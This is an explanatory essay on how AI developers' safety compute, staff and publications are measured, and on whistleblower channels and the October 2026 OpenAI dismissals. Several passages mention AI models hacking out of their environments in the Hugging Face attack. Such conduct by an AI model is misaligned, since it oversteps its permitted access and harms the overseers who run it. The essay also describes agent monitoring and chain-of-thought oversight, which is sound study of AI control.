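In August and September 2026, two developers published estimates of the compute they use for safety. OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring was about 20%. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute, the part of a developer's compute used for research and development rather than for serving customers. The companies measured different activities and divided by different totals, so the figures don't show that OpenAI puts three times as much of its compute into safety. A safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute, staff or money that goes to safety work, can be interpreted only if the developer says what it counts as safety and what total it divides by.

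### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's estimate covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. The company published it on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measurements of how much research its model Claude does and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes the total as the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, so it excludes compute used to answer customers' questions.

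Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety work. The boundaries of these categories are unclear. For example, a test of whether a model can write malware is safety work and a general test of programming ability is not, but engineers may learn much the same thing from both.

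When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reports. The more of this mixed work there was, the more conservative the figures are. If it took 10% of research compute, for example, and Anthropic had credited half of that to safety, the safety share would have risen from 6% to 11%.

The rule is still a good one, because a company that wants to look responsible can describe a lot of ordinary research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend a similar bias for limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling their work. They also treat activities that use very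 little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would be a mistake when judging whether a company neglects its safety team, because an experiment that uses little compute can matter a great deal to safety.

News reports disagree about what a second number in Anthropic's post, 12%, measures. According to Soni and Infobae, it is the safety share of the research that AI carried out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, which would make the number unrelated to safety. Soni and Infobae published within a day or so of the announcement and EconoTimes more than a month later, but the EconoTimes version is plausible. It reports that Anthropic discussed possibly reserving compute for safety and limiting the compute available to AI research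 agents, and a company considering both policies would want a figure for each.

If Soni and Infobae are right, research by AI used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of anything more than half would exceed the 6% of the total that went to safety. Safety's share of the remaining research compute must also have been below 6%. Neither conclusion follows if EconoTimes is right. Only the 12% is disputed, not the 6%, so it is safer to leave the 12% out of any comparison.

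A third version changed both parts of the fraction. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This replaced research compute with computing resources in general, and safety research with monitoring, which Anthropic measured separately. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that Anthropic screens each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Monitoring on that scale must use a noticeable amount of compute, but these numbers don't measure how much, and it is unclear whether the 6% includes any of it.

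It is also hard to say whether 6% is too little. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae. This is true of a lot of interpretability work, which can use a model that already exists. The share alone doesn't show whether a safety team got 6% because it asked for 6%, or because it asked for 15% and managers refused. The complaint from OpenAI's Superalignment team was informative partly because its members described refused requests.

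The choice of week may have affected the measured share, because Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training soon afterwards in response to break-ins by its models. It also briefly stopped its own evaluations, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. A sample from August would have contained less testing in the numerator and less training in the denominator, so the share could have been higher or lower than in July even if the company's priorities hadn't changed.

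Anthropic made this estimate itself and had a reason to want a good number. But the figure is more believable because 6% is well below the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, and because Anthropic could have reported more by counting mixed work. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that all frontier developers should publish such reports and have auditors check them.

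### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

OpenAI's percentage is a monitoring overhead, the extra compute a developer uses to watch what its models do during training or use. The company put it at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to get its output, as opposed to changing it through training. If the monitored models use 10 units of compute for inference, monitoring them takes about 2 more.

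Most of the money goes to a system with several stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI writes that the cost varies substantially between workloads. One likely reason is that a model that sets off more alarms sends more work to the expensive investigators.

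The system has to cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the system to all other use of Astra with tools. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company had monitored its most dangerous work, but not every training run or test that used tools. Wider coverage therefore accounts for part of the resources the system needs.

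In a training run, too, the 20% applies only to inference. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, but the adjustments made to the model afterward are not. If a run used 100 units of compute, 70 of them for the attempts, monitoring would add about 14 units, or 14% of the run. If only a tenth of the company's compute went to such runs, monitoring them would add about 1.4% to the company's total.

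Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, which makes it a real expense for the company while chips are scarce. But the amount of compute used for monitoring is a poor measure of how much a developer cares about safety. If engineers invent a detector that works equally well with half the compute, that amount falls without making anyone less safe. A developer could also double its monitoring while refusing its alignment researchers chips for every experiment.

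### One developer, four percentages

A hypothetical example shows how much the safety share of compute depends on definitions. A developer uses 100 units of compute, 60 for research and 40 for serving customers. Of the 60, 3.6 go to safety research, 2 to monitoring, and 4 to the safety training of products, such as teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons. The 3.6 units are 6% of research compute, the same share Anthropic reported, but the other amounts are not estimates for any real company.

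| What counts as safety work | Units | Share of all compute (100) | Share of research compute (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 3.6 | 3.6% | 6% |
| Safety research and monitoring | 5.6 | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Safety research, monitoring and safety training of products | 9.6 | 9.6% | 16% |

The developer can truthfully report 3.6%, 6%, 9.6% or 16%. The first two count only safety research, and the last two count all three activities. Within each pair, the lower figure is a share of all compute and the higher one is a share of research compute. A press officer would probably choose 16% and a critic 3.6%, and a reader who saw only these figures might think one person was lying.

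Which measure is best depends on the question. Researchers who say they cannot get chips for experiments are competing mainly with other research, so the 6% figure is the most relevant to their complaint. A measure of how much the developer spends on preventing harm should also include monitoring. Safety training is the hardest to classify. It reduces harm, but a company would do much of it anyway, because few customers want a chatbot that insults them or explains how to make nerve gas. A developer that counts safety training should report it separately.

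Misuse filters raise another problem because they mostly run on customers' requests, and so use compute from outside research. Suppose they take 3 of the 40 units for customers. Safety in the broadest sense then comes to 12.6 units, or 12.6% of all compute. If the developer divided those 12.6 units by the 60 units for research, it would get 21%, which is wrong because the 60 units do not include the filters. Compute for filters also grows with sales. If requests double, the filters use about twice as much compute, even though nobody has decided to give safety a higher priority.

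The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on whether the total includes idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample public report for an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, which includes safety, while 7% is idle. The other research makes up 5.9% of research compute. Its share of all compute would rise from 4% to 4.3% if the company left out the idle chips. The change would be larger at a developer that had just received a shipment of chips and was not yet using them.

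Measuring in chip-hours can also overstate a safety team's share of computing power if the team has slow chips, as Superalignment reportedly did. If safety researchers get 6 of every 100 chip-hours, but their chips are a third as fast as everyone else's, they do about 2% of the processing.

The safety share also depends on the period measured. Suppose that safety research uses a steady 3.6 units of compute every week, while total research compute is 36 units in quiet weeks and 80 in weeks with a large training run. The safety share is 10% in a quiet week and 4.5% in a busy one. If half the weeks of the year are busy, the share for the whole year is 6.2%. A developer allowed to choose which week to report could therefore more than double its safety share. Even an honestly chosen week could be unusual, and a figure for the whole year would be much harder to manipulate.

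A developer can give safety research a smaller share of its compute and still increase the amount. If its research compute triples from 60 to 180 units and the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, the compute for safety research doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 units. People disagree about whether the amount or the share matters more. More compute lets safety researchers run more experiments, regardless of what the rest of the company does. But if the work needed to make models safe grows with their capabilities, a team with twice the compute may still be falling behind.

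For other developers, outsiders can at least try to estimate the total compute against which safety's share is measured. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, explains how it estimates the compute used for research and for inference at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) and Meta's AI laboratory. The estimates cover the compute developers use rather than what they own, because some rent much of it from cloud companies. This is especially important for Google, whose chips also serve its cloud customers and older products, so safety's share of all Google's compute would be a poor guide to the share at Google DeepMind. The estimates separate only research from inference, and working out how much of the research compute goes to safety would require the developer's own records.

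### Counting people

Staff are easier to count than chip-hours, but their job titles may not show who works on safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to isolate the environments in which its models run code, cut off risky work from the internet and remove shared services that an agent might exploit. Many of the people who did this were presumably infrastructure or security engineers. Their work may have prevented another break-in, but a search for "safety" or "alignment" in job titles would miss them.

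Job titles and department names can also make a safety staff look larger than it is. A "trust and safety" department may spend most of its time on spam and fraud, and a "responsible AI" manager may mainly prepare documents for customers. News reports can leave out part of a company's description. CNA wrote that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, but the company had also mentioned reliability and privacy.

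Part-time work causes the largest errors. Microsoft counted nearly 350 people in responsible AI in 2023, but only about 120 of them did this work full time. If the other 230 spent a tenth of their time on it, Microsoft had the equivalent of about 143 full-time staff. If they spent half their time on it, the total was about 235. The difference between these two estimates is almost as large as Google's whole responsibility team.

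As with compute, safety's share of staff depends on which total is used. If a developer has 60 full-time safety researchers, 300 researchers altogether and 2,000 employees, safety researchers are 20% of the research staff but 3% of all employees. The 3% figure will fall whenever the company hires salespeople, even if its research staff doesn't change, so the 20% figure is more useful in a dispute about research priorities. Only the share of all employees is available for Kokotajlo's group at OpenAI, so part of the decline in that share may reflect growth in sales and other business departments.

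Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26% of its research and development work, and its 30,000 agents far outnumber any safety team. Twenty safety researchers with thousands of agents may get more done than a hundred with none. So a developer could keep its promise on staff and still leave the safety team short of resources by giving the agents to other teams. In such a company, compute for agents would partly measure staff, and the 12% in Anthropic's post would be very useful if it is the safety share of research by AI.

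Neither measure accounts for quality. An experienced researcher who understands a company's models is hard to replace, so a team can lose more from one resignation than it gains from a new recruit. A team may also have enough junior researchers but no one senior enough to win an argument about chips. Superalignment was reportedly in this position after Sutskever's defeat.

### Counting publications

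Anyone can count a developer's published safety papers. The count gives a minimum for how much safety research the developer has done, and it can show which problems a team has stopped writing about. But it misses unpublished work, which matters especially at OpenAI because of the publication limits that Brundage and Kokotajlo complained about. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a paper about a weakness in a model's safeguards might teach people how to exploit it.

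The rules for counting papers matter as much as the rules for counting compute. Suppose one developer writes 10 safety papers by itself, and another supplies one of the five authors on each of 20 papers. The second developer leads by 20 to 10 if every paper with a company author counts in full, but trails by 4 to 10 if credit is divided equally among the authors. The first method exaggerates the work of a company that often collaborates, but the second may undervalue that work if the company provided the models and the chips.

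Someone also has to decide which papers are about safety, and mixed work is just as hard to classify here. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could be alignment work or a product improvement, and may well be both. Anthropic's rule for compute would exclude it, while someone classifying papers generously from their abstracts would probably include it.

A count of safety publications can rise quickly when a developer starts publishing a new kind of document. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Soni. These reports are valuable because other developers can learn from the incidents. But six incident reports do not take the same amount of work as six research papers, and a company whose models misbehave more often will have more incidents to report.

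The number of papers a safety team publishes also doesn't show how much compute it gets. A theoretical paper may need almost no compute, while a single experiment on a large model may use more than the rest of the team's work in a year. A team that is short of compute may even publish more papers than before if it switches to projects that need less of it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has tried to compare developers by combining many kinds of evidence. Its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The index uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information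 sharing.

The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that people might be unable to control, and none got more than a D+ in that area.

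None of the six areas is specifically about resources, and the institute's summary gives no figures for compute or safety staff at any of the companies. Its most relevant finding is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, where it recommends building one. This agrees with the former employees who spoke to The Verge, but it may not be independent of their accounts, because those had been public for months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Finding no evidence of a team is also weaker than finding that there is no team, especially at a company that publishes little. The institute found two groups working on safety at Alibaba Cloud, one for the company's Qwen models and one for its security, but the summary does not give the size of either.

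The index is more useful for judging who has authority over safety decisions. The experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outsiders can judge who has this authority from published rules, but they cannot work out a compute budget from a safety framework.

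Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing more about the same amount of safety work. Rewarding openness is reasonable, but it makes the overall grade a poor guide to resources. Anthropic might earn credit in a later edition for disclosing its 6% figure, even if an expert thought 6% was far too little. Changes in rank are even harder to interpret, because a company can move up when others get worse. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute praised Meta mainly for a more detailed safety framework and for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

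The cut-off date also limits the July edition's use in the disputes of 2026. The experts graded the companies on evidence that predates the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's merger of safety with research, Google's transfer of its responsibility team, and the two compute figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published that summer.

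## How complaints reach the public and what holds them back

Developers rarely publish what their safety teams asked for and didn't get, so outsiders mostly learn about it from employees. An employee usually complains inside the company first. Taking the complaint to a regulator, a reporter or a court can put more pressure on the company, but it is usually riskier for the employee.

### Inside the company

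A manager is the easiest person to tell, and can sometimes fix the problem the same day. But the manager may have caused the problem. That was Leike's situation if Murati did tell him to stop pressing for the promised compute. In a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An employee can give a manager all the confidential details, but outsiders may never hear of the warning unless something goes wrong.

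An internal reporting line lets employees bypass their manager. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous one, and since January 2026 California has required every large frontier developer to offer one. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and tell its directors about such reports at least once a quarter. Anonymity offers little protection in a small team, though. If only six people know that managers refused a request for chips and the refusal is reported, managers will know that one of those six reported it.

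A board committee can ask for the compute budget and challenge the executives who set it, but only if it knows that something is wrong. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, later testified that the board had not been confident it was properly informed, Courthouse News reported. An employee can tell directors what executives have left out, but she risks angering the people who decide her pay.

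Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of Superalignment, says OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board, a claim that thezvi finds credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

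The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that other employees had raised security problems with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of them came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August 2026, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The Hugging Face attack the month before probably did more to prompt the move than the years of complaints.

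### Regulators and the press

A regulator can demand documents that employees could not safely copy, and it can often keep the name of an employee who complains confidential. But it can act only on a possible breach of a law it enforces. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting misconduct to the authorities. SEC rules prohibit discouraging such reports, but they don't cover how many chips a safety team should get.

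A complaint about a shortage of chips could still concern the SEC if the company had misled its investors about the shortage. Such complaints may become more common as developers sell shares to the public, which Anthropic was about to do in November 2026. The employee would probably need a lawyer. Investigations can take years, and the SEC seldom discusses them while they are under way.

Reporters can publish within days, even if the company has broken no law, and they can compare several people's accounts, as Kahn did with Superalignment. They usually protect their sources' names, but the employer may try to identify the sources. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* asks OpenAI staff to contact its reporters from a non-work phone or computer, using the encrypted messaging app Signal. That precaution may no longer be enough, since OpenAI's investigators asked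 several employees to unlock their personal phones in September 2026.

### Contracts, shares and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbade them to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, that the ban lasted for life, and that those who signed could not even say the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth.

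Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within a week of Piper's report, the company promised former employees not to cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. The threat could have kept people quiet as long as they believed it, even if OpenAI never carried it out, so the silence of those who left before these changes is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

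Former employees still had confidentiality duties, which limit the facts they can reveal but not their criticism. A former employee may call OpenAI careless, but she could break her contract by revealing how many chips her team had. This may help explain why neither Leike nor Saunders gave a figure for Superalignment's compute.

Unvested shares also discourage people from speaking. Developers typically grant shares that employees earn over several years, and those who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet earned. If someone is granted $4 million in shares over four years and leaves after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million, or more if the share price rises. An employee who expects to be fired for speaking out faces the same loss.

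In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law is inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

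"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked developers to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Its boldest request was that companies not punish employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A researcher who thought her team's shortage of compute was dangerous could then have published the figures without being punished, if she had tried those channels first and they had failed.

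An open letter spreads the risk among its signatories, but they all have to agree on the wording, so it rarely includes details about one team's budget. In 2026 Wang wrote that she and 1,385 other people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. The petition shows that worry about the pace of AI development is widespread, but it doesn't show whether any particular safety team is short of chips.

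### Coxon's resignation and complaints about pace

A public resignation gets more attention than most internal complaints, and the speaker no longer has a job to lose. But the speaker also gives up a salary, unvested shares and access to documents that might support the claims. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. He told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). He resigned days after the report came out, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity.

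The attack involved OpenAI's agents, and Coxon worked for Anthropic, a rival. As reported, his warning was about what the whole industry is building and how fast, not about Anthropic refusing his team chips or staff. One way to distinguish the two kinds of complaint is to ask what the employer could do to resolve them. More compute would have met Superalignment's complaint, but Coxon would still have had reason to resign if Anthropic had doubled every safety team's budget. David Robinson's essay is also mainly about pace.

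The two complaints can overlap. Wang and others wanted AI development to slow down so that safety research could keep up, which implies that safety research is falling behind. More compute might not be enough for it to catch up if, as Robinson argues, the main obstacle is missing science.

Confidentiality holds back complaints about resources more than complaints about pace. Coxon could give his warning without revealing anything about Anthropic's budget, but a researcher who wants to prove that her team lacks chips would have to disclose internal figures. Complaints about resources are therefore probably more common inside developers than the public record suggests.

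### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

A court can order witnesses to testify under oath and make a company hand over documents. In spring 2026, former OpenAI employees testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. Safety came up mainly where it helped one side's case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

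Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams. Sutskever told the court that Superalignment was doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". His statement suggests that the company's chief scientist did not consider the team a minor project, but neither statement shows how much compute Superalignment requested or received.

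In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark to a journalist because Murati could be prosecuted for lying. But it concerns a broken process commitment and doesn't establish that OpenAI refused anyone compute.

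Witnesses also have to face the other side's lawyers. OpenAI's attorneys got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The comparison may be right, but it doesn't address her point about the disbanded teams. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict was about those claims, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected its safety staff.

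### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three wanted people to remain able to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is planning something harmful. In 2025 they had worked on an influential paper that described such monitoring as a fragile opportunity. By summer 2026 they were worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

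Balesni tried to get AI companies to agree not to use such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for such an agreement, and in August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed the OpenAI group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

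Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal.

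On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as a suspect and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

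The table gives the reasons as the researchers described them in public.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same as for Korbak |
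| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to end her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their own work. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

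OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had "uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had not fired anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the letter on outside assessors and monitoring, according to the full statement in The Indian Express (2026). OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not say publicly what the three researchers had done.

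Nobody has publicly shown that any of the researchers leaked confidential information. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, but the disappearing messages make it difficult to check what he and the researchers told each other. The lost messages might have revealed a leak or helped show that the researchers were innocent. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

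There is also no proof that OpenAI fired them because of their safety work. Balesni believes it did, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds the reasons weak and thinks it suspicious that they differ for three people fired at the same hour. But one leak investigation could find three different breaches. Criticism of OpenAI was also common among its staff. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did.

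OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Privacy law and the risk of a lawsuit may also limit what the company can say about former employees. But none of this explains why OpenAI didn't tell the three, privately and in writing, what information they had supposedly mishandled, which would have let them answer the accusation.

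Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees afraid to talk to assessors, because nobody knows exactly what the three did wrong. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to assessors and to raise safety concerns. Anthropic has made its own rules clearer. When it gave METR staff access to its systems, it said employees should share information with them, except for certain categories such as the design of its models.

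The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly.

On 16 November OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, although the researchers had feared it would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that all three researchers thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. One evaluator, Apollo Research, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A researcher could therefore tell Apollo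 about a refused compute request, but the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

### What the law protects

Whether the law protects a complaint depends on what the employee reports and to whom.

| Place | Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
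| New York | Labor Law, section 740 | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU | Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| US federal law | Securities laws | Misleading investors, for example | The SEC, and also supervisors at listed companies |

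California's SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for employees of AI developers. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety researchers. A researcher who complains only that her team got 2% of the compute instead of 20% is probably not protected. She has a stronger case if the shortage made the company skip a test that its published safety framework requires, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and a false claim about safety compute might count as one.

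SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, so it does not cover Korbak's conversations with METR. It might cover his and Balesni's warnings to OpenAI's leaders. If either man could show in court that such a warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. To do that, it would probably have to reveal the breach of trust it has refused to describe.

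New York protects employees who report a serious danger even when the company has broken no law, but a report about a shortage of chips would qualify only if the shortage created a specific danger. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give frontier developers new safety duties, so their employees will have more possible breaches to report.

EU protections come closest to covering a complaint about resources. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to give the people who manage serious risks suitable staff, money and computing resources. The code is voluntary, so breaking that promise would not automatically break the AI Act, but could be evidence of a breach. The protections mainly help people who work in the EU, but many of the researchers in these disputes work in California.

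The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. A researcher could rely on it if she could show how a lack of compute had left such a danger unaddressed. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, which Wiblin says would override most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. If the bill removed a developer's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, employees would lose one of the few legal grounds for complaining that the company had not provided the resources to follow it. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

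## How much a complaint proves

An employee with every legal protection can still be wrong about some or all of a complaint. Complaints about safety resources often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that a team had less than the company promised, that it had less than it needed, and that the shortage caused harm.

### Promise, need and harm

Suppose a safety team needs 8 units of compute for its research. If the developer promises 20 units and delivers 10, the team has enough even though the developer broke its promise. If the developer instead promises 5 units and delivers them, it has kept its promise, but the team can't do its research.

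To judge whether a company kept its promise, an outsider needs the promise's wording and a record of what the team received. It is harder to establish that the team needed more, because researchers can nearly always think of another useful experiment. The best evidence of need would be a research plan, written before the dispute, that lists the compute each experiment required, along with a record of which experiments managers refused. In Superalignment's case, the evidence of a broken promise is stronger than the evidence of need. All of Kahn's sources said the team got far less than the promised 20%, but he cites only one as saying the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and he doesn't describe the experiments it had to give up.

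Harm is the hardest to prove. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a team lacked the compute it needed. She thinks that enough compute would have given the team a 30% chance of finding a flaw that nobody else would have found. If the team had found it, she thinks managers would have had a 40% chance of fixing it in time. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of only about 8% that the shortage let the flaw through. If David Robinson is right that alignment lacks science rather than resources, the 30% may be too high.

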